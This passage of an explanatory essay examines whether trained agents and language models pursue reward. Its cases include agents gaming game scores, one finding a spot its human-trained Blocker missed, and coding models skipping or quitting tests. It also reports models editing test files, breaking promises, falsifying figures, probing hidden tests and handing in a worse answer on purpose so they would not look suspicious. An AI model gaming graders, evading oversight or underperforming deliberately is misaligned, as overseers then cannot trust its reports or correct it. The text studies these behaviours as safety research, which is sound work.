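| AIμ and AIXI | Expected reward | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | Predicted reward | Yes, guided by a trained network | Largely |
| Dreamer | Predicted reward, in training only | No | Its design doesn't settle this |

Planning does not by itself make an agent pursue reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that can maximise many other quantities, including some that do not depend on reward.

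MuZero is a less clear case because its network guides which moves its search examines. If training has made the network strongly favour circling, a short search may hardly consider other moves, and the planner's choice will partly reflect that learned preference.

An experimenter could measure this in the corridor by changing the network's prediction for the coin from 1 to 0 and leaving its suggested moves alone. A clean test would also require correcting the estimates of later reward, which would still include coins. If the planner then walked to the door, predicted reward was guiding it. If it kept circling, the suggested moves were mostly determining its behavior.

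## When a trained policy loops or dies on purpose: the boat and the Road Runner

Murphy's program compares scores before every move, so we can tell from its code what it pursues. The boat and the Road Runner agent use trained networks to turn what is on the screen into an action, and the training code does not show what those networks learned to respond to. Evidence of what these agents pursue has to come from what they did and how researchers trained them. Researchers have also examined the internal workings of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

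### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI reported the boat in December 2016, describing it as a reinforcement learning agent without naming the algorithm. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. Circling scored 20 percent more than the human average and more than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so training would have favoured circling even over perfect racing.

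The boat also timed its circle so that it reached the three targets just as they reappeared. Training could have produced this purposeful-looking timing without giving the boat any sense of time. Suppose a target reappears 10 seconds after the boat hits it. A boat that takes 10 seconds per lap hits all three targets every lap. A boat that takes 8 seconds finds them missing on every second lap, so it hits three targets every 16 seconds. Training would strengthen whatever steering produced the 10-second lap, and the finished policy could simply repeat that steering.

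Experimenters could test this by making the targets reappear after 14 seconds. A boat with a fixed turn would keep circling every 10 seconds and miss the targets on alternate laps, while a boat that steered by the targets might widen its circle. But a boat that pursued reward might do the same, so the experimenters would also need to test what happens when the targets stop giving points.

OpenAI reported no test of either kind. The lagoon loop is evidence against the boat mainly aiming to finish the race, at least if it was able to finish. The loop could come from habit, learned value estimates, an aim of hitting the targets or an aim of getting reward.

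### Farming one level of Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found two similar loops in the Atari game Q*bert, in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. They trained their networks with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that repeats three steps:

1. It makes 798 copies of the network and adds different random noise to each copy's 1.7 million adjustable numbers.
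2. Each copy plays one episode.
3. It ranks the copies by score and combines the changes in the best 50, giving more weight to the better ones, to produce the next network.

Reward affects the network only through this ranking. The method doesn't identify which moves led to a good score, so it resembles dog breeding more than gradient descent does. It also doesn't train any part of the network to predict reward.

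In one solution, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life to replace the one the agent had just lost. The agent repeated this over and over.

This loop depended on how Chrabaszcz and colleagues defined an episode. They let each episode continue through several lives, up to 25,000 steps, so that the networks could learn strategies that spanned more than one life. If each episode had ended at the first death, a jump could have earned the points for at most one enemy, and the extra life would have been worthless.

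In the other solution, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. For a reason the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the next level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent quickly gained close to a million points.

The same network often failed to trigger this bug. In 30 tests, each starting with a random number of moves (up to 30) in which it did nothing, it got a low score 22 times. The best training run for Q*bert had a mean score of 263,242, about the average of 8 scores near a million and 22 low ones.

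These failures suggest a fragile routine that worked only from some starting positions. An agent that knew about the bug and wanted the points would have had reason to keep trying, although it might still have failed if the bug required precise timing. Something similar happened in the game Alien, where the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, went to where new enemies appeared, and collected points for destroying them, but could not detect when its invincibility ended.

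### Why the Road Runner dies

In Road Runner, the player gets points for eating birdseed and for knocking out the Coyote, and loses a life by touching him. On Level 1 the player can easily avoid him by running away. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues described the habit of dying on Level 1 as an exploit that trained agents were already known to discover. They trained their own agent with A3C, a policy-gradient method that uses a critic.

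When the Road Runner agent dies on purpose, it loses one life and the game continues with the agent back on Level 1. Dying therefore prolongs the part of the game where the agent scores the most. This makes the exploit more like the boat's circling than like a program that quits before its tests can fail, although a short description such as "the agent kills itself to avoid Level 2" makes it sound like quitting early.

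Whether dying earns the agent more reward also depends on where the episode ends. Suppose the agent is near the end of Level 1. If it runs on, it will collect 5 points on Level 2 before losing a life there. If it dies now, it will collect 12 points by repeating part of Level 1. When the episode continues after a death, dying is worth 12 points and running on is worth 5 plus whatever the agent earns with its next life. Dying is better if we leave later lives out of both totals. When each life is a separate episode, dying is worth 0 because the 12 points belong to the next episode, so the agent should run on.

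Saunders and colleagues ended episodes at each lost life in Space Invaders, but they list no such setting for the Road Runner agent, which used a different algorithm. That agent's returns probably included points earned after a death, since otherwise those points would not have encouraged it to die.

The paper that reports the Road Runner exploit calls it a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in. An agent that usually dies on Level 1 gets little practice on Level 2, so it plays badly there. If it reaches Level 2 slightly more often, it scores less, and training pushes it back towards dying on Level 1. This can happen without the agent comparing the two levels. The exploit also does not rule out that the agent aims at reward, because an agent that cared only about the current episode would have no reason to give up points for practice that would help only in later episodes.

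### Blocking the deaths

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether human oversight could stop an agent from ever taking certain actions during training. For Road Runner, they counted any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe. A person watched the game for the first 4.5 hours of training and blocked moves that were about to cause one. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. When the Blocker blocked a move, the agent received a penalty and had to choose again.

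The agent died rarely at first, but after 16 million frames its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker had stopped the usual exploit, but the agent had found another one. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers thought the Blocker had failed because this position looked so different from the others.

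They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, and trained it again.

| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Average frames between deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Corrected Blocker | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

These figures count actual deaths, not attempted ones, so the improvement does not show that the agent had become less inclined to die. With the first Blocker, only the later rise in deaths came with the new exploit. The death rate also spiked a few times early on, but reward fell during those spikes, so Saunders and colleagues attributed them to other failures of the Blocker.

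The agent's move to the corner looks like good evidence that it had an aim. People often infer a goal when someone finds one route blocked and reaches the same result another way. Here the result was a death that let the agent repeat Level 1. A habit of touching the Coyote in the usual place would not have taken the agent to the corner.

But the agent was still learning. Random exploration could have led it to the corner, and because the Blocker did not recognise the position, the death brought the extra points without a penalty. Training would then have made the agent more likely to repeat the moves that led there. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as randomly searching for examples that would fool the Blocker. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed in the same way, when the agent found different weaknesses.

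The new exploit would be much stronger evidence that the agent had an aim if the agent had found it with fixed weights, or had gone straight to the corner before any death there had led to more reward. Saunders and colleagues do not report either. Their results show that training repeatedly led the agent back to deaths that increased its reward, and each new version of the exploit may have been a new habit.

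### Penalties that did not stop the behaviour

In another condition, Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking the agents after the period of human oversight and relied on penalties alone. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty for a catastrophe larger than the best return agents had achieved without oversight, so no agent could gain overall by causing one. The agents still never completely stopped causing catastrophes.

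The Road Runner agent sometimes got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly, which brought large negative rewards. If a death that increases reward counts as evidence that an agent pursues reward, repeated deaths that greatly reduce reward should count as evidence against that. The agent might still have wanted reward and played badly, but then the deaths in the original exploit are also weaker evidence that it pursued reward skilfully.

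The researchers investigated the cause in Pong, where they had arbitrarily defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. They counted how often an agent tried to do this while the Blocker was still overseeing it. They varied whether the agent kept learning, and whether it chose its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one.

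| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

An agent that always took the most probable action still attempted the forbidden move while it was learning, so random choice was not the main cause. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoided the bottom of the screen, it received no more penalties there, and updates from the rest of the game could gradually weaken the avoidance. Eventually the agent tried the forbidden move again and relearned that it was bad. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

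This fits a learned response that needs regular reinforcement, not an agent that consistently and accurately expects the penalty and wants to avoid it. But a reward-seeker whose expectation faded would behave the same way, so forgetting does not show which kind of agent this was.

### When the sign of the reward decides

The clearest evidence that a constant reward can make agents prolong or cut short an episode comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that calculate the reward with a second network, the discriminator. For each move, the discriminator outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher when the move looks more like the expert's.

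Researchers had been turning D into a reward in different ways. Two of the formulas give these rewards:

| D | Reward of −log(1 − D) | Reward of log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 |

Both formulas give more reward for moves that look more like the expert's. The first is always positive and the second always negative, while ending the episode is worth 0 under both. Under the first formula, even a clumsy move is therefore better than ending. Under the second, 50 more steps of excellent imitation, with D at 0.9, add up to about −5 points, so an agent that can end the episode at once gets more reward by doing so.

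Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a game of three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The first move earns a reward of about 0.3 and the second about 0.48, while going back from state 2 to state 1 earns nothing because the expert never does it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns a total of about 0.77. An agent that goes back once before heading for the goal collects the first reward twice, for a total of about 1.06. It scores higher than the expert even though the discriminator correctly identifies going back as unlike the expert's behavior.

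They also trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5. Every step earned the same positive reward whatever the robot did, so the agent had no information about the expert. It still scored about 1,000 points on the task's own scale, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper episodes can end early, so a constant reward per step was enough to teach the agent to keep going.

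The same positive formula failed in tasks where speed mattered. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to imitate them. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that the formula encourages agents to loop or make small movements near the states the expert visited, because an agent keeps collecting reward as long as it doesn't finish.

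A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's moves from the expert's, so D is low and the reward is negative. When D is 0.1, for example, the agent receives about −2.2 points per step. The researchers say that agents trained this way commonly learn to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

They solved this by letting the discriminator assign a reward to the state after an episode ends. The other methods had implicitly set that reward to 0. Finishing can then earn a high reward if experts usually finish, and ending early can earn a low one if they usually keep going. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks. The ideal agent AIμ's choice of death under a constant penalty depended on the same assumption, that the designers could not change the value of death.

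These results strongly support the prediction that training produces agents that prolong an episode when each step adds reward and shorten it when each step subtracts reward. But like the corridor robots with different penalties per step, the agents that kept going and the agents that stopped early had been trained differently. Even when the sign of the reward changed during a single run, training was still updating the agent. The change in behavior therefore shows how training responds to reward, but not whether a policy pursues reward once training has ended.

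### Between a habit and a search

Some trained agents predict reward when they act but do not search through possible futures. Whether these agents pursue reward depends on how the prediction affects the action.

The Road Runner agent's critic and policy shared a recurrent network, so information about expected reward could have influenced its actions. Saunders and colleagues do not report whether it did.

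A deep Q-learning agent chooses actions by predicted reward, but it cannot update its predictions once its weights are fixed. If such an agent had learned to die on Level 1 of Road Runner, it would keep dying there even after the designers stopped giving points for the birdseed. It seeks reward in a limited sense, but treating its behavior as a habit would better predict how it responds to such a change.

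The predicted quantity may also differ from the score on the screen. Saunders and colleagues used a form of deep Q-learning to train a Space Invaders agent with clipped rewards, so it received no more reward for destroying the valuable mother ship than for destroying an ordinary invader. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and their best Space Invaders agent hit the mother ship every time it appeared. They attribute this kind of behaviour to the larger rewards. If the agent trained with clipped rewards pursued anything like reward, it pursued the clipped reward rather than the game's points.

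### Circling in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on levels with four boxes. The network received 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 points for each step.

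The network often walked in a circle before it touched a box, even though each step of the loop reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the loop gave the network more time to compute. The network is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next and can keep computing a solution while it walks. The pause in Bubble Bobble similarly gave Murphy's search extra time.

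Most of the network's circles began in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake could still make it unsolvable. The researchers gave the network "thinking steps", in which it saw the same picture again and its chosen move had no effect on the game. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles and increased the proportion of levels the network solved.

In another test, researchers waited until the network was about to circle, then gave it the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60 percent of levels, the network then made the same moves it would have made after circling, for at least 30 steps. So in many cases, circling mainly gave the network time to think.

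A rough calculation shows why training might favour this. The agent loses 0.4 points by circling for four steps, and finishing earns a bonus of 10. If we ignore discounting and the points for individual boxes, circling raises the expected score when it increases the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

The researchers also trained new versions of the network that could stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more these networks did it, and it replaced many of the steps they spent circling. The total number of steps spent circling or standing still hardly changed. This supports the view that most circling was for extra computation. But this experiment, like the one that changed the sign of the reward, compares networks that were trained differently.

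Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the circles deliberate. Their experiments show what the circles do, but a network could circle whenever its plan was incomplete without predicting that more time would help. They also tried to tell from the network's internal activity whether it was circling, with little success. The circling may therefore be a habit that helps the network plan.

The network also has a loop that lowers its total reward. In one level, it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes one box onto the target, removes it to make room for the other, and then reverses the exchange, indefinitely. This differs from the boat's loop because, although the network repeatedly earns points for placing a box, it loses them when it removes the box. It also loses 0.1 points on every step and never gets the 10 points for finishing the level.

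Pursuit of reward explains this loop poorly, unless the network was making a mistake. A simpler explanation is that the network plans a route from each box to a target and sometimes fails to account for the other boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues say such failures are rare.

### What the network's plans contain

A trained network that plans might be doing internally what Murphy's program does openly, and it would then matter whether its plans are about reward. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied planning in a Sokoban network of the same design. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity.

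For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both were far more accurate than probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about its future moves. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They also report that changing these internal plans steered the agent's behaviour.

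Bush and colleagues had decided in advance to look for the movements of the agent and the boxes, so finding them does not rule out that the network also contains information about reward. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for reward more directly, with a probe for the critic's prediction of the return. A probe given the whole grid could reproduce this prediction almost perfectly. They thought the probe might be doing so indirectly, by counting the squares the agent was going to step on, since the penalties for those steps largely determine the return.

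The researchers also checked whether the network stored a separate value for each possible plan, as it might if it compared plans by expected reward. They found no such pattern and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of how the network builds a plan. Its internal state includes many grids of numbers, called channels, which match the squares of the game. In what they call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The network fills in these numbers as follows:

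1. It starts short pieces of path beside the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
3. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase some or all of it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger number suppresses the weaker one.

The researchers tested the role of the path channels by erasing what they carried over from the previous step. The network's success rate fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other channels. There were more path channels than other channels, but erasing only as many path channels as there were other channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3 percent. The researchers could also change the agent's next move by editing the path channels.

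This is good evidence that the plans help determine the moves. The plans also resemble predictions of reward, because targets produce positive numbers, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network tends to take the path with the higher numbers. The 2025 analysis therefore found more competition between possible plans than the 2024 study had.

But the numbers in the path channels don't include the penalty for each step. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a 10-step route to a target should be worth 0.4 less than a 6-step route, yet its numbers are no lower. The network usually takes the shorter route because a path grows only a few squares at a time, and a short path connects the box to the target first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. An agent that compared the routes by expected reward would have taken the extra penalty into account.

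Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the 2025 results show that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization* for a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. They note that this goal differs slightly from the reward the network was trained on. Others may dispute whether extending and erasing paths counts as reasoning towards a goal. If it does, the goal looks more like getting boxes to targets than like reward, which would make it an example of aim (c), something correlated with reward.

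## When a language model ends the test early

Developers often grade a coding model by running tests on the program it wrote. Each test runs part of the program on a known input and checks the result. Suppose the grader gives 1 point if the run reports no failures and 0 otherwise. The model can earn the point by writing a correct program, but it can also make the program quit and report success before the first check, or mark the difficult tests to be skipped. The grader then finds no failures because the checks that could have failed never ran. The Tetris pause had a similar effect, since the game never reached the point where it would have recorded a loss.

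This trick ends the test run early but doesn't necessarily shorten the model's episode. If the model has already submitted its program when the tests start, its episode lasts equally long whether the program quits or runs to the end. So a penalty for each step, which can drive the corridor robot into the pit, gives the model no reason to stop the tests. The model benefits from stopping them only because the grader then doesn't detect the failure.

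Training can strengthen the trick even if the model rarely tries it. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, the model skips the tests 10 times and solves the problem honestly 99 times. The average return is 0.109 across all attempts and 0.1 across the 990 honest ones. Every skip earns 1, so policy-gradient updates tend to make skipping more likely. If the problem is impossible, only skipping earns a point.

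A model with this history might skip tests out of habit, to produce a report without failures, or to earn the grader's point. An experimenter could try to convince the model that the grader now counts a skipped test as a failure, which would give the model a reason to stop only if it was skipping tests to earn the point.

### What a language model can know about its grader

A language model's pretraining data includes text about tests, graders and reward, which is one reason Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. The model can sometimes open the files that contain its tests. Experimenters can also change what it believes about its grader without changing the grader, whereas nobody could have told the boat that its targets had stopped giving points.

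*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that acted on such a belief. The prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. This model came from late in a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

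*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the same study, adds a case in which a model put irrelevant code into its program because a hidden grading file checked for it. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such behaviour is.

The researchers also found that, in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late version of the model wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, the model aimed its final action at the grader without writing about it. They add that even when a model does write about its grader, the reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to what it does next.

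One experiment is to state in the prompt what the grader rewards and see whether the model complies. But a capable reward-seeker may recognise this as a test and do what users want instead, so it can look like a model that cares about users. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 likewise treated the conflict between the stated reward and the users' preference as a test, and wrote its code the way users wanted.

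### How far hacking spreads

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether models that learn to cheat on some coding problems also cheat on others. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with a grader that it can fool. The group trained several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 kinds, with and without asking them to look for exploits.

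| Model | Exploits used when asked | Exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, from OpenAI | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B, from Alibaba | About 35% | Under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but after the same training, only GPT-OSS 20B often used them without being asked. This fits EleutherAI's earlier reinforcement learning experiments, in which smaller Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

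GPT-OSS 20B had apparently learned something more general than 13 separate tricks. It could have learned either to aim at satisfying the grader or to look for gaps in the checks as a broad habit. EleutherAI did not change what the models believed about the grader, so its results don't distinguish these two explanations. The models in the table also learned from worked examples of exploits, and they might have learned something different if they had been rewarded for finding exploits themselves.

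What a model learns from hacking may also depend on whether its instructions allowed the hack. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the kind of training companies use for their products. Højmark and colleagues cite this study as evidence that rewarding a model for overt hacking can lead it to misbehave in other situations. They also cite it among studies of inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the hack. They say this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour because it narrows the difference between what the developers ask for and what the grader rewards.

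If that is right, two models could skip the same tests even though one had learned to cheat and the other had learned to use a shortcut that its instructions allowed. Their behaviour in training would not be enough to predict what each would do elsewhere. Inoculation prompting isn't a complete remedy, though. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models still generalised badly.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

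Højmark and colleagues work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and related risks. To keep models from recognising a test, they changed the models' beliefs through further training instead of through the prompt. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which an AI writes many articles, memos and manuals as though some claim were true, and the model under study trains on that text. The claim might be that OpenAI's graders favour list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, over ordinary loops.

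The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each such claim. The documents described what graders or other authorities preferred, but not how AI models behaved. Otherwise the model might simply have imitated the models it read about.

Changing only a model's belief about the grader gives an ambiguous result. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be seeking the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility belief transfer, and they saw it in early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and switched to comprehensions. Models shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the experimenters could not tell whom each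 model had learned to please.

They therefore made two authorities disagree. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy trains on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of its answers and the second in 40 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that writes comprehensions out of fixed habit has a gap of zero, because both copies use them equally often. A model that follows its users has a negative gap.

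Two other rivals to the grader were OpenAI's leadership, standing for the developer, and a fictional EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least to a coding model. Besides comprehensions, they tested two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and whether a program catches errors or stops when one occurs. They chose these because neither option is more correct, so a model has little reason of its own to prefer one.

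For many of their results, they converted each rate p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), before subtracting. A rate already close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to move, and log-odds correct for this. A gap of one unit can be the difference between 50 and 73 percent, or between 95 and about 98 percent.

The experiment has much of what a fair test of the boat would have needed. The model learns from the documents that the source of reward has changed and, as in outcome devaluation, it gets no reward for any new behaviour before the test.

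To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model in the GPT-OSS family: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please graders favored them over users by 81 points in its use of comprehensions.

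The method did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, which moved the original gpt-oss-120b towards users but did not fully reverse its existing preference for the grader. This is plausible, but it means that a single grader gap is a poor guide to whom a model mainly follows. Comparing the gap across two versions of the same model is more informative, because any bias in the documents affects both.

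### The gap over a training run

The researchers then measured the gap in four checkpoints from the o3 run, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement, and tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader's rival was users, the leadership or EU law. Gaps between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents and obeying whatever authority the documents described, these gaps should have grown too.

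The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task in which the model makes a promise, but weaker and less certain on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that the tasks with weaker growth may bring out less reward-seeking, or that the models may recall the documents less often while working on them.

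A preference about quotation marks matters little in itself, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a preference about honesty. A supervisor has the model promise not to use a file-editing tool, but the model needs that tool to finish its task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents reverse this. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

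| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and it made the promise and broke it. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, where the model would face bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report to regulators.

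The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it was given any of the documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards completion therefore barely changed its behaviour, while documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it much more honest. One would expect this of a model that had already come to assume that graders reward completion.

However, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest in general. Both copies of each checkpoint read about honesty, so this effect alone would not explain the difference between them.

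The honesty result also suggests why further training might not remove reward-seeking. If developers penalised the late checkpoint for breaking promises, it might learn that this grader checks for broken promises without learning to care about keeping them. It would then behave well in any test it expected the developers to grade for honesty.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood Research had rewarded both versions for passing tests on coding problems, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The researchers compared each version with the original model on short Python problems. These figures are for comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three rivals.

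| Model | Grader gap before training to hack | Grader gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

gpt-oss-120b seems to have become more responsive to whatever it believed a grader wanted. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain the change, because comprehensions have nothing to do with editing test files and the synthetic documents never mentioned that trick. If a sudden rise in the gap reliably signals such a change, developers could measure the gap during training as an early warning.

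Kimi K2.5 had learned the same trick, but its gap rose by much less. This fits Redwood's impression from training, where gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. Kimi K2.5 may instead have responded weakly because the documents were about OpenAI, which did not make it. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that two models that cheat in the same way are equally concerned with their graders.

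Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from hacking in their summary of the study, using skipped tests as their example. A model might always mark difficult tests as skipped because it has learned a narrow rule, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeker, meanwhile, might never cheat, because it can often earn a high score by doing the task well. A skipped test is therefore weak evidence of reward-seeking unless other evidence indicates that the model would stop skipping tests if it expected the grader to object.

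### What a large grader gap leaves open

A large gap does not show that a model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model might do this because it values approval, or because it expects approval to protect it from being modified. The researchers say that their definition does not distinguish these motives. Turner's claim is about wanting reward for its own sake, so the researchers' results don't refute it.

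The same method might separate some of these motives. The experimenters could add documents in which scores on a certain kind of task have no effect on a model's later training. If the grader gap then disappeared on those tasks, the model had probably been seeking approval for its consequences. If the gap persisted, the model might value approval itself or want it for other reasons.

Their definition of a grader also includes more than the process that assigns reward in training: it covers whoever or whatever scores a model in an evaluation, and monitors that watch the model in use. By this definition, a model that tries to satisfy a monitor is reward-seeking even if the monitor never gives it a reward.

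The method also has practical weaknesses. Training a model on thousands of documents produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of AI behaviour out of the documents, but they did not broadly compare the altered models with the originals on unrelated tasks. The models also sometimes failed to use information from the documents, even when they could recall it if asked directly. A small gap can therefore mean either that the model does not aim to satisfy the grader or that it did not use the belief.

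The evidence that the gap grows with training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Because that run included no safety training, the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. More capable models may also recognise that someone has planted a belief in them and hide how they would otherwise have acted on it.

Looking inside a network avoids some of these problems. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found different internal activity in its model Claude Fable 5 depending on how easy a task was to hack, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This shows that information about the grader affected what the model did, but a model can use such information without aiming for the grader's approval.

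### Reflex or pursuit

In 2026, people who study and use these models disagreed about how far such findings apply outside tests. One side distinguishes reflexes, much like the corridor robot's fixed habit, from flexible pursuit of reward, and says that training on reward can produce either. Suppose a model has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped, then works on a project whose testing tool ignores the mark. A model with a reflex keeps adding the mark to no effect, while a model that pursues reward notices that the failures still count and looks for another way to avoid them.

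This side holds that most of the bad behaviour people see in everyday use is reflexive. For example, a model may habitually praise its own honesty, presumably because graders liked this in training. When a user complains, the model agrees and accurately explains why the habit is annoying, then does it again in the next answer. If it were trying to please the user, or a judge who could see that the user was displeased, it would have stopped.

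They also argue that a model which treated every request as a graded exercise would be of little use. If a user asked how to organise a program, it would search for an answer key that doesn't exist. People get useful help with such questions, often from the same models that cheat in evaluations. So these models probably pursue reward mainly in situations that resemble the graded exercises they were trained on.

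The other side replies that models also cheat fairly often in ordinary coding work and adapt to what they believe a grader wants. Besides the grader gap, it can cite two cases collected by Højmark and colleagues that a fixed reflex would be unlikely to produce. In an evaluation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about tests it could not see. Anthropic described a model that gained access to answers without permission and handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

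Models' usefulness is at most weak evidence against reward-seeking. Graders can score a program for clarity and good design as well as for passing tests. When a model can't guess exactly what such a grader is looking for, doing what the user wants may be its best way to score well, so a reward-seeker could be helpful most of the time. Developers may also train models on human judgements after the coding exercises, and this later training may explain why the models behave better in conversation.

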